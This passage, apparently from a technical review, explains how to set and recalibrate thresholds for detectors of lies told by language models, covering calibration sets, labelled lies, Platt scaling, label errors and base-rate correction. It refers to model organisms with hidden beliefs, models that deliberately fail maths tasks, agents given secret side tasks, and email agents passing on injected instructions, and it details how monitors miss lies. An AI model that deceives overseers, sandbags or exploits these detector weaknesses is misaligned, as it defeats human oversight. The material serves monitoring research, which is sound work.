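Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar problem with probes for unsafe requests. They set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a dataset about prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). They then tested it on the safe prompts in XSTest, which superficially resemble dangerous ones. Probes trained on the monitored model itself raised false alarms on 27% of these prompts, and probes carried over from another model did so on 31%. The similar figures suggest that the choice of harmless prompts caused most of the increase in false alarms.

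Alpman and Altun then used half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts to set the threshold and the other half to test it. Over 100 random splits, the average FPR was close to 5%. A single split would be less reliable because, with 125 prompts in each half, the measured FPR would vary by chance with a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points.

They point out that any scoring rule, even a random one, would have an average FPR near 5% if the calibration and test prompts came from the same source. It is more useful to compare the probes by their TPR at that FPR. Probes trained on the monitored model caught 86% of unsafe prompts, while two kinds of probe transferred from other models caught 81% and 51%.

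Honest denials may be as hard for a lie detector as these safe questions are for the probes, although the did-you-lie probe, with its threshold set on Alpaca, did well on prompted denials.

### New templates for the same tasks

Even a change of template can invalidate a threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a classifier that tries to stop AI email agents from passing malicious instructions to one another. It measures how much of a reply's text overlaps with the emails the agent has read, and doesn't use activations.

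Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest score. This allowed up to three false alarms per calibration set, or less than 2%, but there were none, so the four highest scores in each set must have been tied. Xiao then tested the thresholds on another 192 legitimate replies from each model. These came from the same four kinds of task, but with new request wording and a new format for the source emails. The FPR was 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol.

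If the 192 calibration replies had been independent, the absence of alarms would have ruled out an FPR above 1.6% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies each. If replies to the same template tend to score alike, the set may give little more information than 24 independent replies, which could only rule out an FPR above about 12%. Luna's 7.8% is within that limit, but Sol's 35.9% is far above it, so the new templates or formats must have changed Sol's scores. Xiao changed both at once, so we can't tell which was responsible.

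The stricter, calibrated threshold also made DonkeyRail nearly useless. Of the 19 Luna replies that spread an instruction to two more agents, DonkeyRail caught 11 at its default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold.

### Calibration sets that combine several settings

One response to these failures is to pool honest replies from many sources. This is better than relying on one unrepresentative source, but the resulting FPR is an average that depends on the mix of replies. At DonkeyRail's default threshold, 36% of Luna's legitimate replies raised an alarm. The rate was 0% for ordinary acknowledgements, 4% for paraphrases, 65% for replies that reused a template and 77% for quotations. The FPR would therefore be much higher in an office where people often quote each other than in one where they mostly confirm meetings.

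In the running example, all scores are two points higher in setting B than in setting A. Suppose the maximum FPR is 1% and the user can combine honest replies from both settings in three ways to set the threshold.

| Method | Threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool equal numbers from A and B | 4.05 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 15% | 83% |
| Use the stricter of the two thresholds | 4.33 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 9% | 75% |
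| Use a separate threshold for each | 2.33 in A, 4.33 in B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |

The pooled threshold meets the 1% limit overall, but it flags honest replies in B at twice that rate and misses most lies in A. Using the stricter threshold for both keeps false alarms within the limit in each setting but misses even more lies. Separate thresholds are best here, as long as the user can tell which setting a reply belongs to and has enough honest replies from each. For 95% confidence in a 1% limit, that means at least 299 honest replies from each setting.

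### Scoring calibration replies correctly

A well-chosen calibration set still gives the wrong threshold if its scores are calculated differently from the scores the threshold is applied to. Cooney and colleagues found this mistake in the code for the reply probe, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens but compared it with scores averaged over whole replies.

Unequal reply lengths may have made that threshold too low, although Cooney and colleagues did not test this explanation. Suppose 950 of 1,000 honest replies have 300 tokens each, with token scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 50 replies have ten tokens each, and every token in them scores 3. These short replies make up 5% of the sample but contribute only 500 of its 285,500 tokens, less than 0.2%. The 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is therefore about 2.4,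 barely higher than it would be without them. Each short reply averages 3, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies flags 5%. Taking the 99th percentile of the reply averages instead would put the threshold at 3.

Tied scores can cause a similar problem, especially with judges that give whole-number grades. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 honest replies from 0 to 10, and gives three of them a 9 and forty an 8. The fifth-largest score is 8. Flagging only replies that score above 8 flags three, which is consistent with the guarantee, but including those that score exactly 8 flags 43, an FPR of 4.3%.

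The simplest safeguard is to run the finished detector on the calibration replies and count the alarms. Xiao found that the software used to produce DonkeyRail's published error rates estimated them by interpolating between points on the curve of TPR against FPR, instead of applying the stated threshold. For one version of the classifier, the published FPR was 50%, but only 23 of the 1,500 harmless examples (1.5%) raised an alarm.

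### A checklist for the honest sample

The honest replies should resemble those the detector will see in use. Before relying on a threshold, a user can check the following:

- They come from the same model, including any fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models whether they had hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on only one each. A detector based on such answers would need a different threshold for Llama.
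- They have the same format, with the same kind of system prompt, tools, written reasoning and follow-up question. In their October study of agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran each agent in the same environments with and without a secret side task, so the honest runs had the same format as the dishonest ones.
- The replies and the conversations around them are of similar length. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a general follow-up question caused false alarms in long agent runs, so they used a more specific one there. They also balanced their probes' training data for length and number of messages.
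- They cover the same topics and tasks, in roughly the same proportions. If those proportions are likely to change, the user should check the FPR for each important group separately.
- The model had a similar temptation to lie but told the truth. Cooney and colleagues' control questions for the model organisms come much closer to this than Alpaca instructions. But with one reply to each, the 80 controls in their test about the user's gender could support an FPR limit no lower than about 3.7% at 95% confidence.

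The first and last items can conflict. The closest match for a lie is the same statement made honestly, such as a denial of a hidden goal by a model that doesn't have the goal. Getting that match usually requires a different model, whose scores may be systematically higher or lower than the monitored model's. A user can set one threshold from the other model's honest denials and another from the monitored model's honest answers to similar questions, then use the stricter of the two.

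## Using labelled lies from the new setting

A threshold set from honest replies limits false alarms but does not control the TPR. Controlling both also requires labelled lies from the new setting. Pacchiardi and colleagues named this remedy for the experiments in which their usual threshold would not have worked. A few dozen labels can be enough to set a roughly correct threshold, but measuring how well it works takes hundreds. Someone also has to check that the examples labelled as lies really are lies.

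### What new labels can fix

The simplest option is to keep the detector and move its threshold, which is enough if all the scores have shifted or stretched together.

A user who also wants probabilities can fit them to the old scores. *Platt scaling* does this with the formula

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *s* + *b*)))

where *s* is the detector's score, *a* is the slope and *b* is the intercept. The user picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression with the old score as its only input. If the detector already outputs a probability *p*, as Pacchiardi and colleagues' does, it is best to use the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as *s*. With very few labels, the user can keep the old slope and refit only the intercept.

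*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of a lie never falls as the score rises. The user sorts the labelled replies by score, starts with each reply as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring one has a smaller share of lies. The share of lies in each final group becomes the probability for its replies. Suppose six replies, from the lowest score to the highest, are honest, honest, lie, honest, lie, lie. The middle two merge and get a probability of 0.5, while the first two get 0 and the last two get 1. Two replies are too few to justify a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so isotonic regression usually needs more labels than Platt scaling.

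*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), which tests classifiers that look for wrong labels in training data, reports that a few dozen examples are enough. That may be true for probabilities in the middle of the range, but a few dozen honest replies contain almost no information about the highest-scoring 1%, where a strict threshold has to go.

| Method | What the user fits | What it can repair |
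|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One number | Decisions after any change that moves all scores together |
| New intercept | *b* | Probabilities after a uniform shift |
| Platt scaling | *a* and *b* | Probabilities after a shift or a stretch |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step curve | Probabilities after a less regular change that keeps the ranking |
| Retraining | The detector's weights | Poor ranking |

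When the base rate and the weight given to each kind of error are fixed, the three methods that fit probabilities lead to the same kind of decision as a new threshold on the old score. Their advantage is that if either changes, the user can calculate a new threshold without collecting more labels. None of these methods helps a detector separate lies from honest replies that now have similar scores. That is why Al Zami and colleagues gained so little from setting a threshold on each dataset separately.

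### Correcting the intercept in setting B

In setting A, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the log-odds that a reply with score *s* is a lie are 3*s* − 4.5. In setting B, every score is two points higher. If a user labels 100 lies and 100 honest replies from B and applies A's formula to them, the resulting probabilities add up to about 167 lies, although there are only 100.

The user keeps the slope at 3 and lowers the intercept until the expected number of lies is 100, which happens at about −10.5. The corrected formula, 3*s* − 10.5, gives a probability of 50% at a score of 3.5, the threshold that restored A's error rates in B. If 0.1% of replies in use are lies and a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms, the same formula gives a threshold of 4.27, two points above the best threshold for A.

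Correcting only the intercept can give wrong probabilities if the scores have stretched. If all the scores in A doubled, the right formula would be 1.5*s* − 4.5. A user who kept the old slope and refitted only the intercept would get 3*s* − 9. Both formulas give 50% at a score of 3, so a threshold of 3 would still work. But at a score of 4, the user's formula gives 95%, when the true probability is 82%.

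A lower slope can mean either that the scores have stretched or that the scores of lies and honest replies overlap more. For example, the slope would also fall to 1.5 if the honest replies in A scored 1.5 points higher and the scores of the lies didn't change. The AUC distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at 0.983 after a stretch but falls to 0.856 after the rise in honest scores.

### How many labels are enough

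Detectors can learn to rank replies from very few examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues normally trained theirs on 1,792 examples, but found that as few as 30 could give an AUC above 0.9 on lies of the same kind.

A few labelled examples can be enough to place a threshold. Suppose a user in setting B labels 15 lies and 15 honest replies and puts the threshold halfway between the two groups' mean scores. In 95% of such samples, the threshold will fall between about 3.14 and 3.86, and the balanced accuracy will be at least 92%. The best possible threshold gives 93%, and the old threshold from setting A gives 65%. These figures assume that the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not.

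However, the user won't know the error rates. Over that range of thresholds, the true FPR varies from 3% to 13%. If the detector flags one of the 15 honest replies, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR is 0.2% to 32%.

The TPR is similarly hard to measure. If a detector catches 45 of 50 lies, the estimated TPR is 90%, but the 95% interval is about 78% to 97%. If the true TPR were at the lower end of this interval, the detector would catch 45 or more of 50 lies only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the detector would catch 45 or fewer equally rarely.

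| Lies in the test | Lies caught | 95% interval for the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

An auditor who needs a TPR of at least 95% to rule out a hidden goal can claim that rate with 95% confidence if the detector catches 59 lies out of 59, or 92 out of 93. These calculations assume the lies are independent, so ten replies to the same question don't count as ten lies.

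To guarantee a minimum TPR, one can use the same ranking method as for honest replies, but count up from the lowest score. With 50 lies, being 95% confident of catching at least 90% of lies requires a threshold just below the second-lowest score, which misses only one of the 50. In setting A, this typically gives an FPR of about 12%, nearly three times the 4.3% that would result from having enough lies to locate the 90% point exactly.

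### Retraining with more labels

When the ranking has failed, the user needs labels to retrain the detector. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra labels help. They trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts for each model. In the training data, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements of fact.

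More labelled transcripts helped less when the detector had the model's activations. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUC by about 0.17 when the detector had only the reply's text and token probabilities, and by about 0.06 when it also had activations. With activations from just one layer, 100 transcripts gave an average AUC of 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Without activations, even 3,000 transcripts gave only 0.90.

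These gains hardly carried over to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access to activations, the AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. When the detectors used activations, their AUC on unfamiliar kinds held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while it kept rising on the familiar kind. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples taught the detectors details specific to one kind of lie. There were exceptions, such as a Gemma model on lies about its own characteristics.

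A user with several hundred labels of one kind may therefore do better to collect another kind than more of the same. Hopkins and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they fine-tuned language models as lie detectors. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples.

The study is less useful for choosing thresholds, because it measured only AUC. Many of its 3,000 transcripts were near-repeats, because they came from about 315 statements per model. This may partly explain why the later transcripts added so little.

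### Testing the threshold on different examples

A threshold nearly always performs better on the labels the user chose it from than on new ones, because the user picks the threshold that best fits that sample, including its chance patterns.

A detector that gives random scores shows how large the effect can be. Its true balanced accuracy is 50% at every threshold. But if a user has *n* lies and *n* honest replies and reports the best balanced accuracy found on them, the average result will be

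0.5 + (4^*n* / C(2*n*, *n*) − 1) / (4*n*)

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. With ten of each, this useless detector appears to have a balanced accuracy of 62%. With 50 of each it appears to have 56%, and with 500 of each, 52%.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and count errors on the rest. If there are too few labels for that, the user can cross-validate:

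1. Divide the labelled replies into five parts, keeping all replies to the same question or template together.
2. Choose a threshold on four parts and count the errors on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the test once, and add up the errors.
4. Choose the final threshold using all the labels.

The total estimates how well this way of choosing a threshold works, not the exact error rates of the final threshold. The safety margin described for honest replies is still needed, because the final threshold's FPR can exceed the limit by chance.

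Keeping related replies in the same data split matters because a detector may otherwise recognise a question instead of a lie. Goyal and colleagues put each statement entirely in either the training data or the test data. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on a separate set of 3,000 samples whose trivia questions and system prompts did not appear in the final test.

Every other choice made by looking at the labels has the same effect, whether of layer, follow-up question or detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that the 2025 study behind their reply probe found that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in TPR. Picking the layer that does best on the test data would therefore exploit a lot of chance variation.

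In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that users who know the kind of deception in advance can get some of that gain. The charts in Goyal and colleagues' study have a similar bias because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data.

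### Spending labels near the threshold

Labelling a random sample is wasteful when lies are rare. If 1% of replies are lies, a random sample of 600 will include about six lies. Sampling high-scoring replies at a higher rate finds many more, but makes the sample unrepresentative, so the user has to reweight it.

Suppose the user has 100,000 unlabelled replies from setting B, of which 1,000 are lies. The user divides the replies into three bands by detector score and labels 200 chosen at random from each band.

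| Score | Replies | Lies among them | Lies found in 200 labels | Replies represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 634 | 500 | 158 | 3.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 16,050 | 477 | 6 | 80 |
| Below 3 | 83,316 | 23 | 0 | 417 |

A threshold of 5 catches half of all lies. But 158 of the 164 lies the user found score above 5, so the unweighted TPR is 96%. Weighting each lie by the number of replies it represents gives about 500 lies above the threshold and 480 below, for a TPR of 51%.

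The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, compared with 20 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 2,500 labels to reach ten points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the middle band, where each lie found stands for 80 lies, so moving some labels there from the top band should make the estimate more precise.

Skipping the lowest band is risky because a user who never labels low-scoring replies will never discover a kind of lie that the detector misses completely. Labelling the band can, however, make the estimate jump. There is about a one-in-20 chance that its 200 labels include a lie, and that one lie would count as 417 and reduce the estimated TPR to 36%.

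Labels can be expensive enough to make this worthwhile. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that thoroughly checking one coding agent transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. At $2,000 each, 600 labels would cost $1.2 million.

### Where labelled lies come from

Researchers usually ask models to lie, because ordinary use rarely produces lies when they are needed. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted the subject model to write a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same query, then kept the pairs that a judge confirmed. About 90% of queries produced a usable pair. The replies were in the model's own words, but the prompts may still have made the lies different from those it would tell unprompted.

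Such differences can change which threshold works. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their detector's score closely tracks how likely the model is to lie again. They tried 16 prompts that told GPT-3.5 to lie once and then be truthful, and two mostly worked. The detector's average score was 0.58 after these one-off lies and 0.0 after honest replies. An average of 0.58 means that more than a quarter of the one-off lies must have scored below 0.8, so a user who had set a threshold of 0.8 using more persistent lies would have missed them.

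*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants were sceptical of the labels that are easiest to obtain. They rated transcripts of models instructed to deceive, and datasets in which models agree with users, as too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on instructed lies, so their in-distribution AUCs may be a poor guide to the labels a real audit would need. EleutherAI noticed a related limitation in the competition it entered, where many of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

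### Does the model believe otherwise?

It is hard to establish that a model believes its own reply is false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. This is narrower than lying, but many of the paper's objections apply to lies too.

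Some false statements may be reflexes. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have only learned a response to the name. Other false statements may be fiction. In one test scenario, a secret service agent hides a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

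A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, anyone who labels answers by comparing them with what Gemini says without the prompt would mislabel an honest answer as a lie.

Researchers have considered several ways around these problems. Statements that the model knows are false are easier to collect if they don't also have to be intended to deceive, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Labels taken from the model's written reasoning are often clear for current models, but they miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but nobody could confirm this without examples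 of strategic deception.

The best reply is that beliefs about plain facts can often be measured. For factual lies, Hopkins and colleagues asked the model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and checked whether it contradicted itself and stood by the new answer when challenged. They argue that a model that does both has gone wrong, whether or not we call it lying. They acknowledge that this test works less well for role-play. It also doesn't show whether the pressure changed the model's belief.

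Cooney and colleagues built new model organisms in response to the objections. Besides checking the models' written reasoning, they tested whether the hidden belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked the models that secretly believed the user was female to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On these tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 acted on their belief in 60% and 78% of cases, respectively. The models that deliberately fail at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

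That is good evidence that the beliefs are more than a reflex, but Cooney and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of this approach. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. The labelled lies are therefore ones that somebody could detect in at least one way, and the TPR measured on them may overestimate the TPR on lies that leave less evidence.

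### What wrong labels do to the threshold

Cooney and colleagues also checked the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. In this part, a model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gives it when the user says that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, but answers the same question correctly under neutral conditions. The researchers asked another model, trained not to refuse requests, whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct.

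For replies by Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. It also judged that 20% of the questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and that another 10% had several defensible answers or none. The checking model makes mistakes too, but the researchers' spot checks suggested a similar error rate. In a different version of the test, made with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the checking model judged only one label wrong and 15 questions ambiguous.

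The figure is higher among lies probably because models change their answers more readily when a question is ambiguous, which would concentrate bad questions among the supposed lies.

Suppose a share *u* of the examples labelled as lies are honest, and a share *v* of those labelled as honest are lies. If the mislabelled replies have scores typical of what they really are, then

measured TPR = (1 − *u*) × TPR + *u* × FPR

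measured FPR = (1 − *v*) × FPR + *v* × TPR

In setting A, the detector has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% at a threshold of 2.33. If all the disputed labels were wrong, so that *u* = 0.34 and *v* = 0.13, the label errors would lower the measured TPR to 50% and raise the measured FPR to 11%.

A threshold chosen from these labels can be much worse than the measurements suggest. In setting A, a threshold of 1.72 catches 90% of lies and flags 4.3% of honest replies. But if 34% of the labelled lies are honest replies, the detector can flag 90% of the labelled lies only by flagging most of those honest replies too. The user would lower the threshold to −0.54, which flags 71% of honest replies. Even if only 10% of the labelled lies were honest, the threshold would fall to 0.94 and flag 17% of honest replies.

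The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy is safer, because random labelling mistakes multiply the measured difference between TPR and FPR by the same factor, 1 − *u* − *v*, at every threshold. This lowers the reported balanced accuracy but doesn't change which threshold is best. The best threshold can change if the mistakes depend on the score, for instance because labellers tend to be fooled by the same replies as the detector.

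The distance between the AUC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. With the disputed shares above, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.765. Random labelling mistakes would pull a good detector's AUC towards 0.5 but not below it, so they cannot explain why Goyal and colleagues' detector for Llama had an AUC of only 0.49 in this setting.

A user who has estimated *u* and *v* by carefully rechecking a random sample can recover the true rate:

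TPR = ((1 − *v*) × measured TPR − *u* × measured FPR) / (1 − *u* − *v*)

In the example, the formula corrects the measured 50% to 75%. But it also multiplies any sampling error in the measured TPR by about 1.6 (0.87/0.53), so correcting for bad labels afterwards is a poor substitute for collecting good ones.

If the aim is to guarantee a minimum TPR, the lowest-scoring labelled lies are the most important to recheck, because they determine the threshold. The person rechecking them should not see the scores, since knowing them would make it tempting to decide that any statement the detector missed wasn't a lie.

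## Adjusting the threshold without new labels

Labels are hard to get, but unlabelled replies are usually plentiful. If their scores in a new setting are about two points higher than before, the scores alone can't show whether the user should raise the threshold by two points.

Suppose a detector scores a large batch of new replies. Four fifths of the scores follow a bell curve centered at 0, and the other fifth follow one centered at 3. The high-scoring replies may be lies, as in setting A, or the batch may contain no lies and the high-scoring replies may be honest ones of a new kind, such as fiction. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation on the scores can tell them apart, however large the batch.

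The two cases need very different thresholds. A threshold of 2.33 flags 15.8% of the replies either way. If the high scorers are lies, it catches 75% of them, and 95% of the flagged replies are lies. If they are fiction, every flagged reply is a false positive, and the threshold must rise to 4.64 to bring the FPR down to 1%. In the first case, that threshold would catch only 5% of the lies.

Every method for adjusting a threshold without labels therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed, and the user can't confirm it from the scores. But a few labels may be enough for a rough check. In the example, someone who reads five randomly chosen flagged replies and recognises all five as harmless stories can practically rule out the first case.

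### Standardising the scores

To standardise scores, the user takes a batch of replies from the new setting, subtracts the batch's mean score from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The threshold is then a number of standard deviations above the mean. If every score rises by two points, the mean does too, so the standardised scores stay the same, as they do if every score doubles. Standardising can therefore undo a uniform shift or stretch, but it can't change the AUC within a setting.

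Speaker verification, which checks whether a recording is of the claimed speaker, has long used this idea. *Z-norm* scores recordings of other people against the claimed speaker's voice model, then uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to standardise the new recording's score. *T-norm* gets its comparison scores by testing the new recording against other people's voice models. In both, the developers know that the comparison scores come from voices that don't match. A lie detector would similarly need to be standardised against replies known to be honest, because an unlabelled batch may contain lies, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

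In Setting A, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean honest score catches 75% of lies. If 20% of the batch are lies, the batch mean rises to 0.6 and the variance to 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 2.44, which gives a standard deviation of 1.56. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the batch mean is then about 4.23, where the detector catches 11% of lies.

Extreme scores affect the median, and the median distance from it, less than they affect the mean and standard deviation. Replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance (rescaled to match the standard deviation of a bell curve) puts the threshold at about 3.47. The detector then catches 32% of lies, which is better but still less than half of what it would catch with a clean batch.

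Standardising assumes that the scores have all shifted or stretched together, and that both settings have the same share of lies and the same mix of honest replies. Repeating it regularly can also hide an increase in lying. If the model starts lying more often, the mean score and the threshold rise, so the detector catches a smaller share of the lies.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses a simpler correction in one of its charts, subtracting each probe's median score on Alpaca replies. This is closer to Z-norm, since the replies are presumably honest. It would remove a shift in the scores but not a change in their spread. The chart compares probes and doesn't test a threshold.

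Goyal and colleagues came closer to testing standardisation on lie detectors, although they standardised the probe's inputs instead of its score. Each input is a number derived from the text, the token probabilities or the activations. They normally standardised the inputs with means and standard deviations from the training transcripts. As a check, they recalculated both from the new replies, without using the labels, and scored the replies again.

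This can change the AUC because rescaling each input by its own standard deviation alters how much it contributes. For lies about the model's own characteristics, the average AUC changed by no more than 0.014. In three other tests it changed by up to 0.03 or 0.04, and by as much as 0.11 for a single model. Since the study measured only AUC, it doesn't show whether a threshold would have carried over better.

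The batches in this check also contained very different shares of lies. Of Llama's 2,134 answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, 134 were lies, compared with 540 of Qwen's 587 denials that it knew such answers. Standardising the scores in Qwen's batch would put the average lie near zero, so a threshold well above zero would miss nearly all the lies.

### Flagging a fixed share of replies

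A user can also flag a fixed share of each batch, such as the highest-scoring 1%. A change in the scores then has no effect on which replies are flagged, as long as the replies stay in the same order. The review team described earlier, which can check 200 of 100,000 replies a day, would flag the top 0.2% and always have 200 to check.

Flagging a fixed share of replies keeps the workload constant, but the error rates still vary. If the batch contains no lies, every alarm is false. If 20% of the replies are lies, flagging 1% can't catch more than one lie in twenty, however good the detector is. The table compares this rule in setting A with standardising, which uses a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the batch mean. A threshold set on honest replies alone would give a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% in every row that contains lies.

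| Lies in the batch | Standardised: TPR | Standardised: FPR | Top 1%: TPR | Top 1%: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0% | – | 1.0% |
| 1% | 71% | 0.7% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.03% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002% |

Both rules do reasonably well when lies are rare and miss most lies when lies are common. A user who knows the base rate can do better by flagging that share of replies, taking the highest-scoring ones. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed lies, so precision and TPR are equal. In setting A with 20% lies, flagging the top fifth gives 87% for both. But if the user expects 20% lies and the model has told none, this method falsely flags a fifth of the replies.

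The rule also needs a batch of scores to rank. A monitor that has to classify each reply as it arrives can set today's threshold at the score that marked off the top 1% yesterday, but the number of alarms will then vary with the traffic. There seem to be no published tests of fixed-share flagging on lie detectors. The method can't improve the AUC, and whether it keeps error rates steady depends on how stable the base rate is.

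### Correcting for a new base rate

If the only change is how often the model lies, the user can correct the detector's probabilities by rescaling the odds to the new base rate, as described earlier. But the user often doesn't know that rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes two ways to estimate it from unlabelled data.

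The older method starts from the alarm rate. Rearranging the formula for the share of replies that raise an alarm gives

base rate = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where the TPR and FPR come from old labelled data. In setting A, a threshold of 1.5 has a TPR of 93.3% and an FPR of 6.7%. If 24% of new replies raise an alarm, the estimated base rate is 20%.

Saerens and colleagues propose using the detector's probabilities instead, in a repeated calculation:

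1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct every new reply's probability to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of lies and honest replies from setting A, and it then scores a large new batch in which 20% of the replies are lies. The first pass lowers the estimated share of lies from 50% to about 26%, and later passes bring it to about 20%.

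In an experiment on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets where one class made up between 10% and 90% of the examples. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated it at 14.7% on average, and the older method at 18.1%. Correcting the network's probabilities with the 14.7% estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. The correction doesn't affect the AUC, so the gain came entirely from better decisions.

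Both methods assume that the scores of lies and the scores of honest replies each keep their old distribution. If these distributions have shifted, the correction can move the threshold the wrong way. In setting B, where every score is two points higher, a threshold of 1.5 flags about 69% of replies even if only 0.1% are lies. With A's error rates, the formula gives a base rate of 72%. A user who flags anything more likely than not to be a lie would then lower the threshold from 1.5 to 1.18 when they should have raised it, and the FPR would rise from 69% to 79%.

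The same danger arises in the batch where a fifth of the replies score high for an unknown reason. Suppose a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms and the user, expecting 0.1% of replies to be lies, has set the threshold at 2.27. The estimated base rate is now 20%, and the best threshold for that rate is 0.43. Lowering the threshold is right if the high-scoring replies are lies, but if they are fiction, it raises the FPR from 16% to 47%.

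Very rare lies are difficult to count this way, even when the scores have barely moved. Suppose the user believes that a threshold of 2.33 has an FPR of 1%, but its FPR in the new setting is 1.5%. With a TPR of 75% and a true base rate of 0.1%, the estimated base rate is about 0.8%, nearly eight times the true rate.

Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed. In their artificial experiment, it detected every change and gave no false positives in the ten runs where the base rate stayed the same. But the test relies on the same assumption as the correction, so a significant result could equally mean that the scores of honest replies have moved.

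The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) predicts whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, it was right 14% of the time with the carried-over threshold and 87% of the time with one chosen on that benchmark. A base-rate correction may not help in such a case because, as the paper points out, the correction starts from the share of positive predictions at the threshold that failed.

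It also rules out *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds by the same number. This makes probabilities more or less extreme but never moves one across 50%, so the decisions at that cut-off don't change. Even the correction that the paper fitted with labels helped only where the base rate had changed. It made accuracy slightly worse elsewhere, and a user would need to know the new base rate to tell which situation applied.

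### Reweighting old labelled replies

If the new setting contains the same kinds of request as the old one but in different proportions, the user can give more weight to the old labelled replies that are typical of the new setting. One way to calculate the weights is to train a second classifier to distinguish old replies from new ones, ignoring whether they are lies. If the two sets are the same size, an old reply's weight is the classifier's probability that it is new divided by the probability that it is old. The user then chooses the threshold as before, but counts each old reply according to its weight.

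For example, suppose 90% of the honest replies in the old set are ordinary statements, whose scores average 0, and 10% are honest denials, whose scores average 1.5. The scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.89 gives an FPR of 1%. In the new setting, half the honest replies are denials, and the same threshold has an FPR of 4.2%. The user gives each old denial a weight of 5 (50% divided by 10%) and each ordinary statement a weight of 0.56 (50% divided by 90%). Recalculating with these weights raises the threshold to 3.56, which returns the FPR in the new setting to 1%.

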